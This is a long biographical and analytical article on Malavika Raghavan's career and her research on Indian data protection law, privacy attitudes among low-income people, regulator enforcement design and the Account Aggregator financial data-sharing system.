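# Malavika Raghavan: her career and her work on data protection and digital finance in India

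## Her training and career, from Indian law school to University College London

Malavika Raghavan is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how the digital systems of the state and of financial firms affect people on low incomes. Since December 2025 she has held a research fellowship at University College London (UCL) on who should be legally liable when an autonomous decision system decides badly. From 2016 to 2020 she led the Future of Finance Initiative, a research programme on technology, finance and inclusion that she set up at Dvara Research, an Indian non-profit institute. Her clearest influence on Indian policy came in those years, when the government committee that drafted the country's first general data protection bill cited the programme's research and relied on it for the design and enforcement of the law.

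She came to this subject by way of the London bond market.

### Law school and corporate practice

Raghavan grew up in India and took a five-year law degree, the B.A., LL.B. (Hons), at the National Academy of Legal Studies and Research (NALSAR) in Hyderabad. She later credited NALSAR with making her think early about "what matters in law, for justice, in our society". She wrote this in *Malavika Raghavan*, a speaker profile for the University of Michigan that dates from after November 2020 and is the fullest account of her early career. The Bar Council of Tamil Nadu admitted her as an advocate in 2008. She joined the roll of solicitors in England and Wales in 2011, according to her doctoral profile at the London School of Economics (LSE), also titled *Malavika Raghavan*.

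Her first job was at Allen & Overy, a global law firm, in London, where she stayed for close to six years. She began with a training contract, the supervised work that English solicitors do before they qualify, and worked on banking transactions, mergers and acquisitions, and intellectual property litigation. After that she worked mostly on structured finance and on bond issues in London, Luxembourg and the United States. She specialised in securitisation, according to *Malavika Raghavan*, a profile from On Purpose, a leadership programme she joined later. In a securitisation, a lender pools loans, such as mortgages, and sells investors bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. Bonds backed by American home loans in this way were at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

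The firm also seconded her to the Financial Markets Law Committee. The Bank of England established this body to deal with points of legal uncertainty in the wholesale markets, where banks and other large institutions trade with one another. The secondment gave her some experience of policy questions in a job that otherwise consisted of transactions. (Another Indian privacy lawyer, Malavika Jayaram, also worked at Allen & Overy in London, and readers sometimes need to check which of the two a document means.)

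Raghavan left in 2014, a decision she attributes to the financial crisis. She had started work just as the financial system broke down and governments began rebuilding it. She saw how deeply this affected ordinary people and, as she told the University of Michigan, "how impossible it seemed to shelter the average person from the storm". She struggled to make sense of the system's ethics and her own part in it, and wanted to know how her work in "Big Finance" reached "the person on the street". She gave this account after consumer protection had become her field, and may have simplified her reasons in hindsight. Her next moves support it, however, since none was a return to commercial practice.

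### From Cambridge to Dvara Research

She first went to the University of Cambridge for an MPhil in Public Policy, on a Cambridge Trust scholarship for 2014–15. In October 2015 she joined On Purpose, a leadership programme for people who want to work in social enterprise. Some profiles call her a 2016 fellow, which is consistent with a year-long programme that began in October. She has written that the programme changed her life and how she sees the world.

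Around the same time she worked for two social impact investors. One was Acumen, a non-profit that invests in businesses serving poor people, where she worked with the impact team in London. The other was Big Society Capital, which invests in British charities and social enterprises. She says that at both she was trying to understand what "social impact" means for finance. She also did a project in Chennai with IFMR Finance Foundation, later renamed Dvara Research. On Purpose lists that project alongside the one at Acumen, so she already knew the institute when she took up her post there.

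Dvara Research works on financial inclusion, the access of poorer households and small firms to services such as banking, credit and insurance. It had served as technical secretariat to a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, on financial services for small businesses and low-income households. It had also worked with the finance ministry and the securities regulator, according to Dvara Research's *Policy Research*. A new research programme there could therefore use existing contacts with officials, which a university department or a new charity would have had to build.

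Raghavan set up the Future of Finance Initiative in 2016, in partnership with the Gates Foundation, and ran its research, strategy, staffing and advocacy. Its agenda had three parts:

- the effects of disintermediation in finance, where technology lets customers and providers deal with each other without the usual middlemen;
- the governance of public digital infrastructure, such as state identity systems;
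- the growing use of consumers' data and analytics by financial firms.

Only the first of these is close to her work at Allen & Overy. The other two led her into data protection, and it was in this period that the programme produced its 2017 study of attitudes to privacy and its proposal for enforcing a data protection law. Sai University's faculty page from those years, *Malavika Raghavan*, describes a team concerned with how to design digital finance that harder-to-reach communities and lower-income households can use.

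While in this position, she was also a fellow of the Chevening Financial Services Fellowship at King's College London in 2018 and joined the Asian Privacy Scholars Network that year. On 7 January 2019 Carnegie India (2019), the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, announced her as a nonresident scholar, an outside affiliate who keeps a main job elsewhere. She was to contribute to its work on technology and society and to its annual Global Technology Summit in Bengaluru. It is not clear when this role ended. In December 2025, Carnegie Endowment's *Malavika Raghavan* carried a notice that she was no longer with Carnegie India but gave no leaving date, and the biography underneath still described her as leading the programme at Dvara.

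In fact she had left that job on 1 November 2020, but she stayed on the programme's international advisory board. She also sat on the steering committees of two research groups, the Data Governance Network, based at a Mumbai think tank called the IDFC Institute, and the Indian School of Business's Digital Identity Research Initiative. She was living in Mumbai at the time, and called the Dvara post her favourite role to date.

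### The Future of Privacy Forum, the LSE and UCL

She next became Senior Fellow for India at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, probably in March 2021. The forum's announcement, *FPF announces appointment of Malavika Raghavan as Senior Fellow for India*, is undated, but it mentions India's new rules for online intermediaries, which the government issued on 25 February 2021, and a data protection bill that might pass "in 2021". The forum also filed her portrait among its uploads for March 2021.

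Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who led the Future of Privacy Forum's global privacy work, said at the time that Raghavan would be its adviser on Indian developments "for the following year", but Raghavan has kept the title of senior fellow for much longer. The Forum's *Staff* page listed her among its senior fellows in December 2025, and her profile, the Forum's *Malavika Raghavan*, still gave her the title in the summer of 2026. There is little sign of recent work in the role, though. The biography in her profile has hardly changed since 2021, and the profile lists only two articles by her, one on the intermediary rules of 2021 and one on the data protection bill that the government dropped in 2022.

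By 2021 she had also begun a doctorate in law at the LSE, with a scholarship that ran until 2025. Her supervisors were Orla Lynskey, a scholar of data protection law, and Tarun Khaitan, who works on constitutional law. She studied India's direct benefit transfer system, through which the state pays welfare benefits directly into recipients' bank accounts. She also taught, and was highly commended in the LSE's class teacher awards for 2022–23. In 2023 she became an Associate Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British teaching qualification. In India she has been visiting faculty at Sai University for the Daksha Fellowship, a law and technology programme for practising lawyers.

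Raghavan (2024) described her doctoral research as ongoing in *The role of soft law in the digital state*, a December 2024 post in a series on public values in the automated state that she edited with Lynskey, Alexandra Sinclair and Giulia Gentile. In December 2025 LSE still listed her as a PhD student, with a provisional thesis title. She had submitted the thesis by March 2026, and now describes it more broadly, as a study of rule of law issues in the automated state. In Britain examiners read a thesis after submission and question the candidate on it, and they often ask for corrections before the university confers the degree. Nothing yet confirms that LSE has conferred hers, so it would be premature to call her Dr Raghavan.

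Raghavan started at UCL in December 2025. That May, UCL's *Research Fellow in Law & Technology (Leverhulme Trust Project)* (2025) had advertised a post of the same description. The advertisement names no appointee and offered an immediate start, some six months before hers, but the project is titled "Liability for Autonomous Decision Systems" and it is hard to see what other post hers could be. The fellow joins Carsten Gerner-Beuerle from law, Miguel Rodrigues from engineering and a second postdoctoral researcher, in machine learning. The contract was for twelve months, with a possible six-month extension. If Raghavan has those terms, her first year has just ended and an extension would take her to about the middle of 2027. UCL wanted a candidate with a PhD in law but would appoint someone still waiting for the degree, at a lower grade until it was awarded, which would suit a candidate in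 her position.

### Indian data protection law, 2010 to 2027

When Raghavan moved into Indian policy work in 2016, India had no general data protection law, and it still has none fully in force. Most of her writing responds to some stage of the effort to make one.

Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system, gives residents a number linked to their biometrics, such as fingerprints and iris scans. The government issued the first numbers in 2010 and later used them to pay out welfare. Opponents challenged the scheme in court, and the government argued that the constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy. The Supreme Court referred that question to a bench of nine judges.

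The bench answered in 2017 with the Puttaswamy judgment, named after K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge and the lead petitioner. It held that privacy is a fundamental right. *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) summarises the test for any intrusion on that right, which must rest on law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. Raghavan told the Future of Privacy Forum that the ruling was "undoubtedly" the turning point in the Indian debate. She also said that many of the original litigants came from marginalised groups, which made it harder to dismiss privacy as a concern of the rich. In 2018, a smaller bench upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme but limited its use by private companies.

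Also in 2017, the government appointed an expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, to work out what a data protection law should contain. The Srikrishna Committee published a White Paper that year, then a final report and a draft bill in 2018, which it presented as a "fourth way", distinct from the approaches of the United States, the European Union and China. Both the White Paper and the final report cited research that Raghavan had led.

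The draft became the Personal Data Protection Bill (the PDP Bill), which the government introduced in Parliament in 2019. A joint committee of both houses spent two years on it. In early 2021 Raghavan saw a "large possibility" that Parliament would pass it within the year. Parliament did not, and the government withdrew the bill in August 2022.

Parliament passed a shorter replacement, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act), a year later, and it was published in the official gazette on 11 August 2023. It creates a Data Protection Board to decide on breaches of the law and impose penalties. Most of the Act could not operate without detailed rules, which the government took more than two years to finish. It issued a draft for public comment in January 2025 and the final version on 13 November 2025. According to the law firm TTA's *India's Data Protection Regime Notified* (2025),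 the provisions on the Board took effect when the final rules were issued. Consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent, can register from 13 November 2026. The duties of organisations that handle personal data, and the means of enforcing them, take effect on 13 May 2027.

In August 2026, more than eight months after the provisions creating the Board came into force, Chaudhary (2026) wrote in *India's Data Protection Board* that it existed in law but not in practice, although courts were already referring litigants to it. In February 2026, Venkatesh Nayak, a transparency activist, challenged the constitutionality of several of the Act's provisions in the Supreme Court, including its wide exemptions for the state. According to Anandan, the court was still considering the case in October.

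## The Dvara Research years: a study of attitudes to privacy and a plan for enforcing the law

Two of the Future of Finance Initiative's projects dealt most directly with data protection law. In 2017, when many people assumed that Indians cared little about privacy, the team interviewed people in four parts of India about their personal data. The team also proposed a way for a regulator with limited means to enforce a law that would apply to almost every organisation in the country.

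### "Privacy on the Line"

The initiative carried out the interview study, *Privacy on the Line*, with the design practice of the consultancy Dalberg and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a global partnership for financial inclusion. The fieldwork ran from September to November 2017. The team spoke to 50 people, 30 men and 20 women, in Maharashtra, Uttarakhand, Tamil Nadu and Delhi, half in urban areas and half in rural ones. Dalberg gives the total as "close to 50 people and experts", so a few may have been experts.

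The researchers used human-centred design, a method for studying how people think, act and feel as well as what they say. Interviewers talk to people at length in their usual surroundings and often seek out "extreme users", whose needs are unusually easy to see. Three members of the initiative, Chugh, Aggarwal and Raghavan, explained the reasoning in *Indians Don't Care About Privacy Of Personal Data, Right?*, published in The Quint. A written consent form is obviously useless to someone who cannot read, and the team found that literate people also preferred spoken, graphic or video explanations. The researchers then grouped similar remarks and observations by theme and drew their findings from these themes.

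One interviewee, called Sulekha in the study, lived in a village in Uttarakhand. The information she considered most important was her ration card, her Aadhaar card, her job card for the rural employment scheme and her phone number. When the interviewer asked what price she would sell it for, she said she did not want money but would share it in return for a guarantee that nobody would misuse it. Other interviewees set similar conditions. They were surprised that companies could pass their details to third parties, and they were wary of sharing photos, messages and browsing histories even with their families.

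Most interviewees had experienced fraud, especially by callers pretending to be someone else, and did not know how to protect themselves or get redress. Women worried about their reputations and withheld phone numbers and photos. Most interviewees trusted the government and its institutions but would not trust their staff with personal data, unless the staff came from the interviewees' own community or area. They also thought the agents of banks and mobile networks often leaked data. If a breach harmed them, they wanted full compensation and an easy way to claim it.

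Raghavan had begun to argue from these interviews before the team finished them. In *Data Protection*, an article she wrote during the fieldwork and BloombergQuint reprinted, she warned that lawmakers had a "blind spot". She thought they had middle-class smartphone owners in mind, although 67 per cent of Indian households earned less than Rs 10,000 a month and many families shared a phone. By the figures she cited, 79 per cent of Indian women used mobile phones, but only 20 per cent of those women owned one. A rule that relied on people consenting from their own phones would therefore work badly for most women.

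Raghavan wanted the law to start from what people reasonably expect and from the harms they want to avoid, such as financial loss, discrimination and identity theft. From these she derived "user data rights", including a right to opt out of data collection. Each right would create duties for companies from the moment they collected data until they destroyed it. Her example of an expectation came from a shopkeeper in Chennai, whom she calls Shanthi. Shanthi was sure that her bank would never share her information, because it was a public bank and the manager knew her. If she was wrong, her expectation would still be a reason, on Raghavan's approach, to hold the bank to that standard, whereas a law built on disclosure would only require the bank to correct her.

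Fifty interviews can show what people worry about and how they explain it, including problems that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, such as distrust of local officials among people who trust the state. But they can't establish how many Indians share a view, particularly when the researchers look for unusual cases. Most interviewees had experienced fraud, for example, but that is weak evidence of the national rate. Dalberg's conclusion that people "strongly favour a rights-based approach" also restates the interviewees' wishes in legal terms that few of them are likely to have used.

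A larger survey supports some of the findings. In July 2018 CUTS, an Indian consumer organisation, questioned 2,400 people in six states. Scroll.in (2018) reported that they hesitated to reveal their medical history and financial details. But they guarded their phone numbers less carefully than their email addresses, though Sulekha had counted her phone number among her most important information. Nine in ten of them used the internet, so the survey offers little evidence about the people Raghavan thought lawmakers were overlooking.

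### Whether poor customers will pay for privacy

Researchers, mostly in richer countries, have described a "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but give it up for very small rewards. CGAP later tested whether this was true of poor customers in Kenya and India. In its first experiments, people choosing between hypothetical loans generally picked the more expensive one if it protected their data better. CGAP took this as evidence of a business case for privacy, although the participants had not spent any money.

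CGAP's *Study Shows Kenyan Borrowers Value Data Privacy, Even During Pandemic* describes a 2020 experiment with real loans, run with the Busara Center for Behavioral Research in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi. Busara offered people 500 Kenyan shillings (about $5) for seven days. At 4 per cent interest, it could keep the borrower's data permanently and share it with others. At 6 per cent, it had to anonymise the data and could not share it unless the law required this. Of the 171 people who heard the offer, 100 took a loan, and 52 of those chose the more expensive one. With so few borrowers, the true share could be between about 42 and 62 per cent, so it is unclear whether a majority would pay for privacy. But almost nobody would have paid the extra 10 shillings if privacy had been worth nothing to them. The other 71 people declined both loans, half of them because they did not want to show Busara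 their mobile money records, so 52 per cent probably understates the concern.

The Indian experiment instead offered people a discount for giving up privacy. CGAP worked with Eko, a company that lets customers send money home through small shops. Customers could pay the normal fee, or get Rs 20 off if they let Eko use data such as their phone number and location for marketing. The median customer sent Rs 4,000 and paid a fee of about Rs 60, so the discount was about a third of the fee. Most customers refused it, both in a sample of 210 before the pandemic lockdowns and in one of 632 during them, according to CGAP's *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya*. A larger share accepted during the lockdowns, often because they needed the money, but the later sample also included North India, where customers were more willing to accept.

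These refusals are harder to interpret than CGAP suggests. Some customers feared fraud or a trap, and one said, "No brother, I am a poor man. I don't know these things." Such customers may have been refusing an unfamiliar offer from a shopkeeper, and keeping the normal fee was easier anyway. Even so, their reasons closely resemble the fears in *Privacy on the Line*. The two experiments make it hard to argue that poor people only say they care about privacy.

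More recent evidence, on a much larger scale, shows that protecting privacy can also reduce access to credit. Until 2019, Indian lending apps typically required access to a borrower's contacts, call logs and text messages, and lenders could press for repayment by contacting friends and relatives. Google then barred Android apps from using such data for lending. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers* summarises a study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues of more than 200,000 applications to one large lender. Applications from Android users rose by about 26 per cent, while those from iPhone users, whom the change did not affect, stayed about the same. Some of this rise must reflect relief at the end of a humiliating method of debt collection. But the lender now had less information about applicants, and its approval rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. The researchers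 estimate that borrowers still gained slightly overall, by 0.23 to 0.60 per cent, but younger, poorer and first-time borrowers, whom Raghavan wanted the law to serve, lost out most.

### A plan for enforcing the law

People who cannot tell who leaked their phone number need someone else to police the organisations that hold it. The initiative proposed a model for this, combining risk-based supervision with responsive regulation. The same model appears in an abstract for a March 2019 seminar at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in New Delhi, although the notice lists the speaker as Kaliya Young (2019), a fellow at the think tank New America.

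The abstract starts from two difficulties. The first is the "market-wide enforcement perimeter". A data protection regulator is responsible for nearly every organisation that holds personal data, from hospitals to shops, whereas a banking regulator oversees the banks it has licensed. The second is detection, since it is hard to establish that an organisation has broken the rules and often harder to show what harm followed. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent caller, for example, can rarely tell which company the caller's information came from.

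Both difficulties weaken penalties after a breach. A fine deters only if companies expect the regulator to catch them, and it does nothing by itself for the person who has lost the money. The model therefore moves the regulator's main effort to an earlier point. It has three main steps:

1. The regulator identifies the organisations that would do most damage if someone breached their data. It considers the danger both to individuals and to the wider system.
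2. It concentrates its supervision on those organisations, before anything has gone wrong.
3. It chooses from a range of tools, some to prevent a breach and others to limit the effects of one.

Responsive regulation is a way for a regulator to choose among its tools. An Asia Times article explained it to Indian readers while the Srikrishna Committee's White Paper was open for debate. The regulator starts at the bottom of a pyramid, with guidance, training and codes of practice. If an organisation does not comply, the regulator moves up to notices and warnings, public naming and compulsory audits, and finally to investigations, fines and compensation orders. The measures at the top must be severe enough to deter the worst offenders, or nobody will take the advice at the bottom seriously. The article recommended this approach for India because data protection there was so poor that a strict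 law would at first meet mass non-compliance.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator has enough inspectors for only a few organisations at a time, and must choose among a payments processor that serves 200 banks, a lending app with five million borrowers and a tuition centre with 300 pupils. A breach at the processor could disrupt payments across the country, so it ranks high for risk to the system. The app holds bank details and contact lists, which criminals could use for fraud or blackmail, so it ranks high for risk to individuals. The tuition centre ranks low on both, so the regulator sends it a leaflet and inspects it only if someone complains.

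At the app, the inspector finds that former employees can still log in to the customer database. No breach has occurred, so the regulator explains the problem and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the company closes the accounts, the regulator takes no further action. If the company does nothing, the regulator issues a formal warning, then orders an outside audit, and finally imposes a fine if the company still refuses. If the data leaks in the meantime, the regulator can require the company to warn its customers quickly and compensate those who lose money. Under a system that relied on penalties alone, the regulator would probably not learn that former employees still had access until one of them had sold the database.

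The ranking leaves customers of organisations near the bottom at greater risk. A careless tuition centre could leak children's addresses for years without being inspected, and thousands of small organisations like it may together hold more data than the app. A regulator can reduce this risk by inspecting a few low-ranked organisations at random, but that leaves fewer staff to inspect the others.

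### The Srikrishna Committee

According to Raghavan's biographies, the Committee of Experts relied on the initiative's research for the design and enforcement of the law. The White Paper is unlikely to have drawn on the finished interview study, because the interviews went on until November 2017. The Committee was still consulting sources on 20 November, but it asked for public comments by 31 December. The initiative's earlier work could have reached the Committee in time for the White Paper, and the study in time for the final report of July 2018.

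The Committee shared Raghavan's concern with ordinary people. Its members wrote in the foreword to the White Paper that the law must take account of what ordinary Indians think, including people "perhaps new to data but with clear views on right and wrong", but they did not name the source of this idea. They also considered heavier duties for organisations that create more risk, including registration, audits and a designated data protection officer, which fits with risk-based supervision. However, European law already contained such duties and the Committee studied it closely, so the resemblance cannot show that the idea came from Dvara. Raghavan's biographies are better evidence that the Committee relied on the enforcement model, but they are her own account.

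### Doubts about the regulator's capacity

Suyash Rai, a consultant at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, doubted that an Indian regulator could do what the Committee had in mind. He was responding to the White Paper, not the initiative, but his objections apply to both. In *Comments on the White Paper published by the Committee*, he used the World Bank's governance indicators to point out that India ranked 123rd of 209 countries for regulatory quality in 2016. Nearly all the countries whose laws the Committee cited most often ranked near the top.

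Rai (2018), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Data Protection*, borrowed a framework from the economist Lant Pritchett and the sociologist Michael Woolcock. They hold that states find it hardest to build capacity for work that requires many decisions and a lot of judgement in each. Vaccination requires many decisions but little judgement, while monetary policy requires few decisions but a lot of judgement. Data protection requires a lot of both. Rai argued that a new regulator that takes on too much at once may copy the procedures of a good regulator without achieving anything, or impose bans and excessive fines to look effective. It might even build its own surveillance system to monitor compliance. He wanted the regulator to start with a narrow mandate and take on more as it became more capable.

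Risk-based supervision answers part of this objection, because a regulator that concentrates on a few hundred organisations has fewer decisions to make. But each decision requires more judgement. Officials have to compare a hospital with a payments company, and later decide whether a firm deserves another warning or a fine. Rai noted that it is fairly easy to agree that a data breach has happened, while experts can disagree widely about how best to prevent one. His example is awkward for the initiative, which wanted the regulator to do more of the harder work of prevention.

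Anirudh Burman, of Carnegie India, where Raghavan had recently become a nonresident scholar, was more concerned about cost and power. In a 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he criticised the Committee for proposing a European-style law without weighing its economic costs against its benefits. His *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020) examined the PDP Bill. Most participants in Carnegie India's roundtables, who included academics and technology companies, pointed to provisions that could make regulation ineffective or burden firms heavily. Burman also found too few checks on the "vast supervisory powers" of the government and the proposed regulator. Such checks matter in a preventive model because the regulator can enter and audit a company that has not yet harmed anyone. The initiative's proposal did cover institutional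 design, but a regulator of this kind would need particularly clear limits and a quick route of appeal.

The initiative's own later work gives the doubters some support. In a policy brief on the PDP Bill, its team counted at least 82 things that the government and the new regulator would have to do to put the law into effect. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Avoiding Capacity Overload in Data Protection Frameworks* cited this count in questioning whether regulators would have the capacity. It also gave evidence from Peru, where five banks were appealing against penalties because they disagreed with the data protection authority about what consent required. An official at Peru's banking supervisor thought the supervisor was sometimes better placed than the authority to oversee banks' use of data. The initiative's model called for coordination between regulators, and the Peruvian dispute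 suggests that this would take them a good deal of time.

### The Data Protection Board

Earlier drafts of the law provided for an authority that could both write and enforce regulations. Parliament eventually created the Data Protection Board, which cannot make regulations, as Express Computer (2025) noted; the government keeps that power. The Board receives reports of data breaches, hears complaints and decides whether someone has broken the law. It has the powers of a civil court and can issue binding directions, according to the law firm JSA's *Data Privacy (Edition 8)* (2024). It can impose penalties of up to Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees, or about $26.5 million). Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) adds that these penalties are civil only and that appeals go first to the telecoms tribunal, within 60 days.

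With the lending app, the Board would normally act after a breach or a complaint, whereas the initiative's regulator would already have sent an inspector. The DPDP Act does keep some of the preventive approach. Under section 10, the government can designate "significant" organisations, partly by the volume and sensitivity of their data, and these must appoint an independent auditor and assess their own risks. But the government does the ranking, and the organisations do much of the checking themselves. The Act also lets the Board accept a voluntary undertaking from an organisation instead of continuing a case, a modest form of responsive regulation. Rai's advice to begin with a narrow mandate has partly prevailed, although the Board still has to cover the whole economy.

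It will do so with only five decision-makers. The government has provided for a chairperson and four other members, on two-year terms that it can renew, and advertised the posts on 6 May 2026, according to DPDP Wiki. The short terms give members a reason to avoid displeasing the government, which is one of the country's largest holders of personal data. At the start of August 2026, Chaudhary found that the government had still not appointed anyone.

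By then a court had sent the Board a case. In April 2026 Parth Sharma asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to stop Instagram from ending encrypted messaging, which he said violated his right to privacy. The government's lawyers replied that he should have gone to the Board first, and the judges agreed. They gave him seven days to submit his complaint and gave the Board, which had no members, fifteen days to hear him and issue a reasoned decision.

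## Her analysis of India's system for sharing financial data

While Parliament was considering the PDP Bill, the Reserve Bank of India was already setting up a system to move people's financial records between institutions with their consent. The Reserve Bank licenses companies called Account Aggregators to transfer the data. Raghavan and Anubhutie Singh, a policy analyst on her team at Dvara Research, examined the system in a two-part article. Tech Law Forum @ NALSAR, a student-run group at Raghavan's old law school, published both parts on 30 December 2019.

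At that point almost nobody had used an aggregator, so Raghavan and Singh were judging the system's design from its documents. The Reserve Bank of India had issued its directions in September 2016 and approved the first companies in 2018. Its *Technical Specifications for all participants of the Account Aggregator (AA) ecosystem* (2019) came out seven weeks before the article, and the system did not launch until September 2021.

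### One loan application

Suppose that a tailor with a savings account at one bank asks a different lender for Rs 25,000. On paper, the tailor would collect bank statements and take them to the lender, whose staff would check them. Tripti Jain (2021), in *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent*, worked out from official documents and interviews how an aggregator replaces this:

1. The tailor signs up on the aggregator's app or website with a name and mobile number. The aggregator finds accounts registered to that number, and the tailor chooses which to link.
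2. The lender sends a consent request through the aggregator. It must state what information the lender wants, for what purpose, who will receive it and when the consent expires.
3. The tailor accepts or refuses.
4. If the tailor accepts, the aggregator tells the bank. The bank encrypts the records so that only the lender can read them, and sends them through the aggregator.
5. The lender decrypts the records and decides on the loan.

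The request also specifies whether the lender wants only to view the records, to store them until the consent expires, to check a fact the tailor has supplied, or to receive a stream of new transactions. The tailor can later pause or revoke the consent, and can look up which consents are in force.

This way of handling consent is called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group, developed it with NITI Aayog, the government's think tank. They also intended it for other records, including health records, but finance was the first sector to use it.

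### The case for the system

In *Building safe consumer data infrastructure in India*, Raghavan and Singh saw lower costs as the main attraction of the data-sharing system. They cited a government committee's January 2008 report, in which transaction costs on loans of up to Rs 25,000 came to 12.95 per cent of the loan at Central Bank of India and 8.62 per cent at ICICI Bank. On a Rs 25,000 loan, that is about Rs 3,238 and Rs 2,155. A lender has to recover that money from the borrower or decline to make such small loans.

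These figures were almost twelve years old when the article appeared, and they include the cost of work that an aggregator cannot do, such as inspections after the bank has approved a loan. They show how expensive small loans were, but not how much the new system would save. If it cut the cost at Central Bank of India by a quarter, for example, it would save about Rs 809 on the tailor's loan. Raghavan and Singh added that customers would gain financially only if firms passed on their savings or used the data to offer more suitable products.

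The designers of DEPA also hoped that banks would lend against evidence of income instead of collateral. A tailor who owns no property but receives steady payments could then qualify for a loan. CGAP, which had worked with Raghavan's team on the 2017 interviews, presented aggregators as India's solution for sharing data while protecting customers. In the month of the launch, Rajeshwar Rao, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, told an iSPIRT event that technology could transform finance (*Regulatory framework for account aggregators*, 2021).

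### Why consent is not enough

Raghavan and Singh recognised DEPA as a form of notice and consent, which protects people by telling them how an organisation will use their data and asking them to agree. They considered consent "necessary but not sufficient" for three main reasons.

One is that people give too little weight to future harm. Raghavan and Singh drew on the economist Alessandro Acquisti, who describes an "immediate gratification bias", in which people overvalue the present compared with every later period. Suppose the tailor gives a future loss half the weight of a gain today. Sharing data that brings a benefit of Rs 200 now and an expected loss of Rs 300 later will look worthwhile, because the loss feels like Rs 150. If the tailor does this with ten lenders, the expected net loss is Rs 1,000.

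The Eko customers who refused CGAP's discount did not behave like this, but a small discount is much easier to refuse than a loan someone needs.

Similarly, their second reason is that a customer who rejects a provider's terms usually loses the service, so agreement may be weak evidence of what the customer wants. Jain found that refusing to use an aggregator carried no penalty at the time, because borrowers could still apply in other ways. Her evidence came from people who ran or worked for aggregators, some of whom also expected lenders to set the terms of consent for loans in advance. So the tailor could avoid the aggregator but could hardly withhold the bank records and still expect to get the loan. One founder told her of proposals to make enrolment compulsory, which reminded her that Aadhaar began as a voluntary scheme and later became a requirement for many purposes.

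Finally, Raghavan and Singh warned that a system designed for smartphones would work badly for people with basic phones or poor connections. Jain put smartphone penetration in semi-urban and rural India at 14 per cent. She also found that each user needed a personal mobile number, which excluded many women who shared a phone with their families. The early apps were designed for users who could read, although even literate people interviewed in 2017 had preferred spoken or graphic explanations. Developers at a 2020 hackathon had proposed voice assistants and automated calls, but these were not yet in use.

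Raghavan and Singh therefore wanted "strong accountability systems and access controls that operate independent of consent". Such a rule might bar a lender from collecting five years of spending records for a loan of Rs 25,000, even if the borrower agreed. It would protect borrowers who underestimate the risk as well as those who have no other lender. It could also make credit harder to get, as Google's restrictions on Indian lending apps did for some borrowers. A regulator would have to work out which records help predict repayment.

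### A feminist critique of consent

Jain's report builds on her earlier work with Anja Kovacs, in which they applied feminist thinking about sexual consent to data. In their view, data is increasingly an extension of the body, so companies should not treat it simply as a resource. Someone may say yes because they have little choice, and agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to the next. People should also be able to negotiate, or to answer "maybe".

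By this standard, Jain thought aggregators were clearly better than the usual long page of terms, since customers could give separate consents, revoke them and keep a record of them. But the requests were written mainly by lenders, and borrowers could only accept or refuse. Borrowers could not see the records before the bank sent them, or correct any mistakes. Jain also worried about how the data might be used, for example by an insurer that charged someone more after seeing how often they bought alcohol or cigarettes.

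Jain is more hopeful about consent than Raghavan and Singh, and believes that better conditions can make it work, but they want similar things in practice. Jain asked the Reserve Bank to set out who may collect which data, for how long and with what type of consent. Their agreement is not entirely independent, because Jain interviewed Raghavan.

Raghavan overstated the problem in that interview when she said that the Reserve Bank's directions placed no restrictions on how firms could use data obtained through the system. Jain's own report cites a provision that bars a lender from using or disclosing the data except as the consent specifies. The weakness was enforcement. Banks had to log the requests they received, but lenders did not have to log what they later did with the records, so a borrower would struggle to prove misuse.

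Raghavan and Singh also questioned whether the Reserve Bank was the right regulator. In a November 2020 conference paper, summarised by Jain, they pointed out that aggregators do not really carry out financial activities, although the Reserve Bank treats them as a type of finance company. In their view, a central bank had neither the mandate nor the expertise to regulate every flow of information in the financial sector. The objection has some merit, but without a data protection authority there was no obvious alternative.

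### Privacy by Design

In the second part of their article, Raghavan and Singh mapped the system's published technical standards onto the seven principles of Privacy by Design. Ann Cavoukian, who introduced the idea in the 1990s, wanted engineers to build privacy into a system from the start instead of leaving users to protect themselves. Her principles are:

1. prevent invasions of privacy before they happen;
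2. protect privacy by default, without the user having to do anything;
3. make privacy part of the system's architecture;
4. accommodate other legitimate aims without trading privacy away;
5. keep data secure from collection to deletion;
6. let outsiders verify how the system works;
7. put the user's interests first.

At the end of the first part, they had called DEPA a "heartening" step but said it would need "many more features" to ensure privacy and security by design.

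Ankit Kapoor was much more positive in *Operationalizing Privacy by Design* (2023). He agreed that consent alone was not enough. He thought Cavoukian's principles were too vague to guide engineers, and he assessed the system against eight more specific strategies, such as minimising data, hiding it from outsiders and giving users control. He concluded that the system "exceptionally embodies" Privacy by Design. In his view, encryption kept the aggregator from reading the records, the consent request limited what the bank sent, and the logs let auditors check what had happened.

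Kapoor's verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. He acknowledged that a lender could evade a deletion date by keeping a copy in another database, and that a company that both supplies and receives data could combine them with its other records. But he attributed the second problem to the company's own architecture and considered his strategy of separating databases "mostly irrelevant" to aggregators. His high mark is reasonable if it covers only how well the aggregator itself protects privacy. But the tailor's main risk comes from the lender, which must be able to read the records to use them.

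Kapoor and Jain also differ on how much control borrowers have. Kapoor says users can select which details to share, even from a single bank statement. The developers Jain interviewed expected services such as asset management to offer this choice, but expected lenders to decide in advance what loan applicants must provide. The technical standard may allow borrowers to select details even if lenders do not.

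### Adoption and governance

Few people used the system at first. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Nurturing a User-Driven Governance Entity* put the number of users at 4.76 million at best, or roughly 0.34 per cent of India's population of about 1.4 billion. The paper incorrectly gives the share as less than 0.1 per cent.

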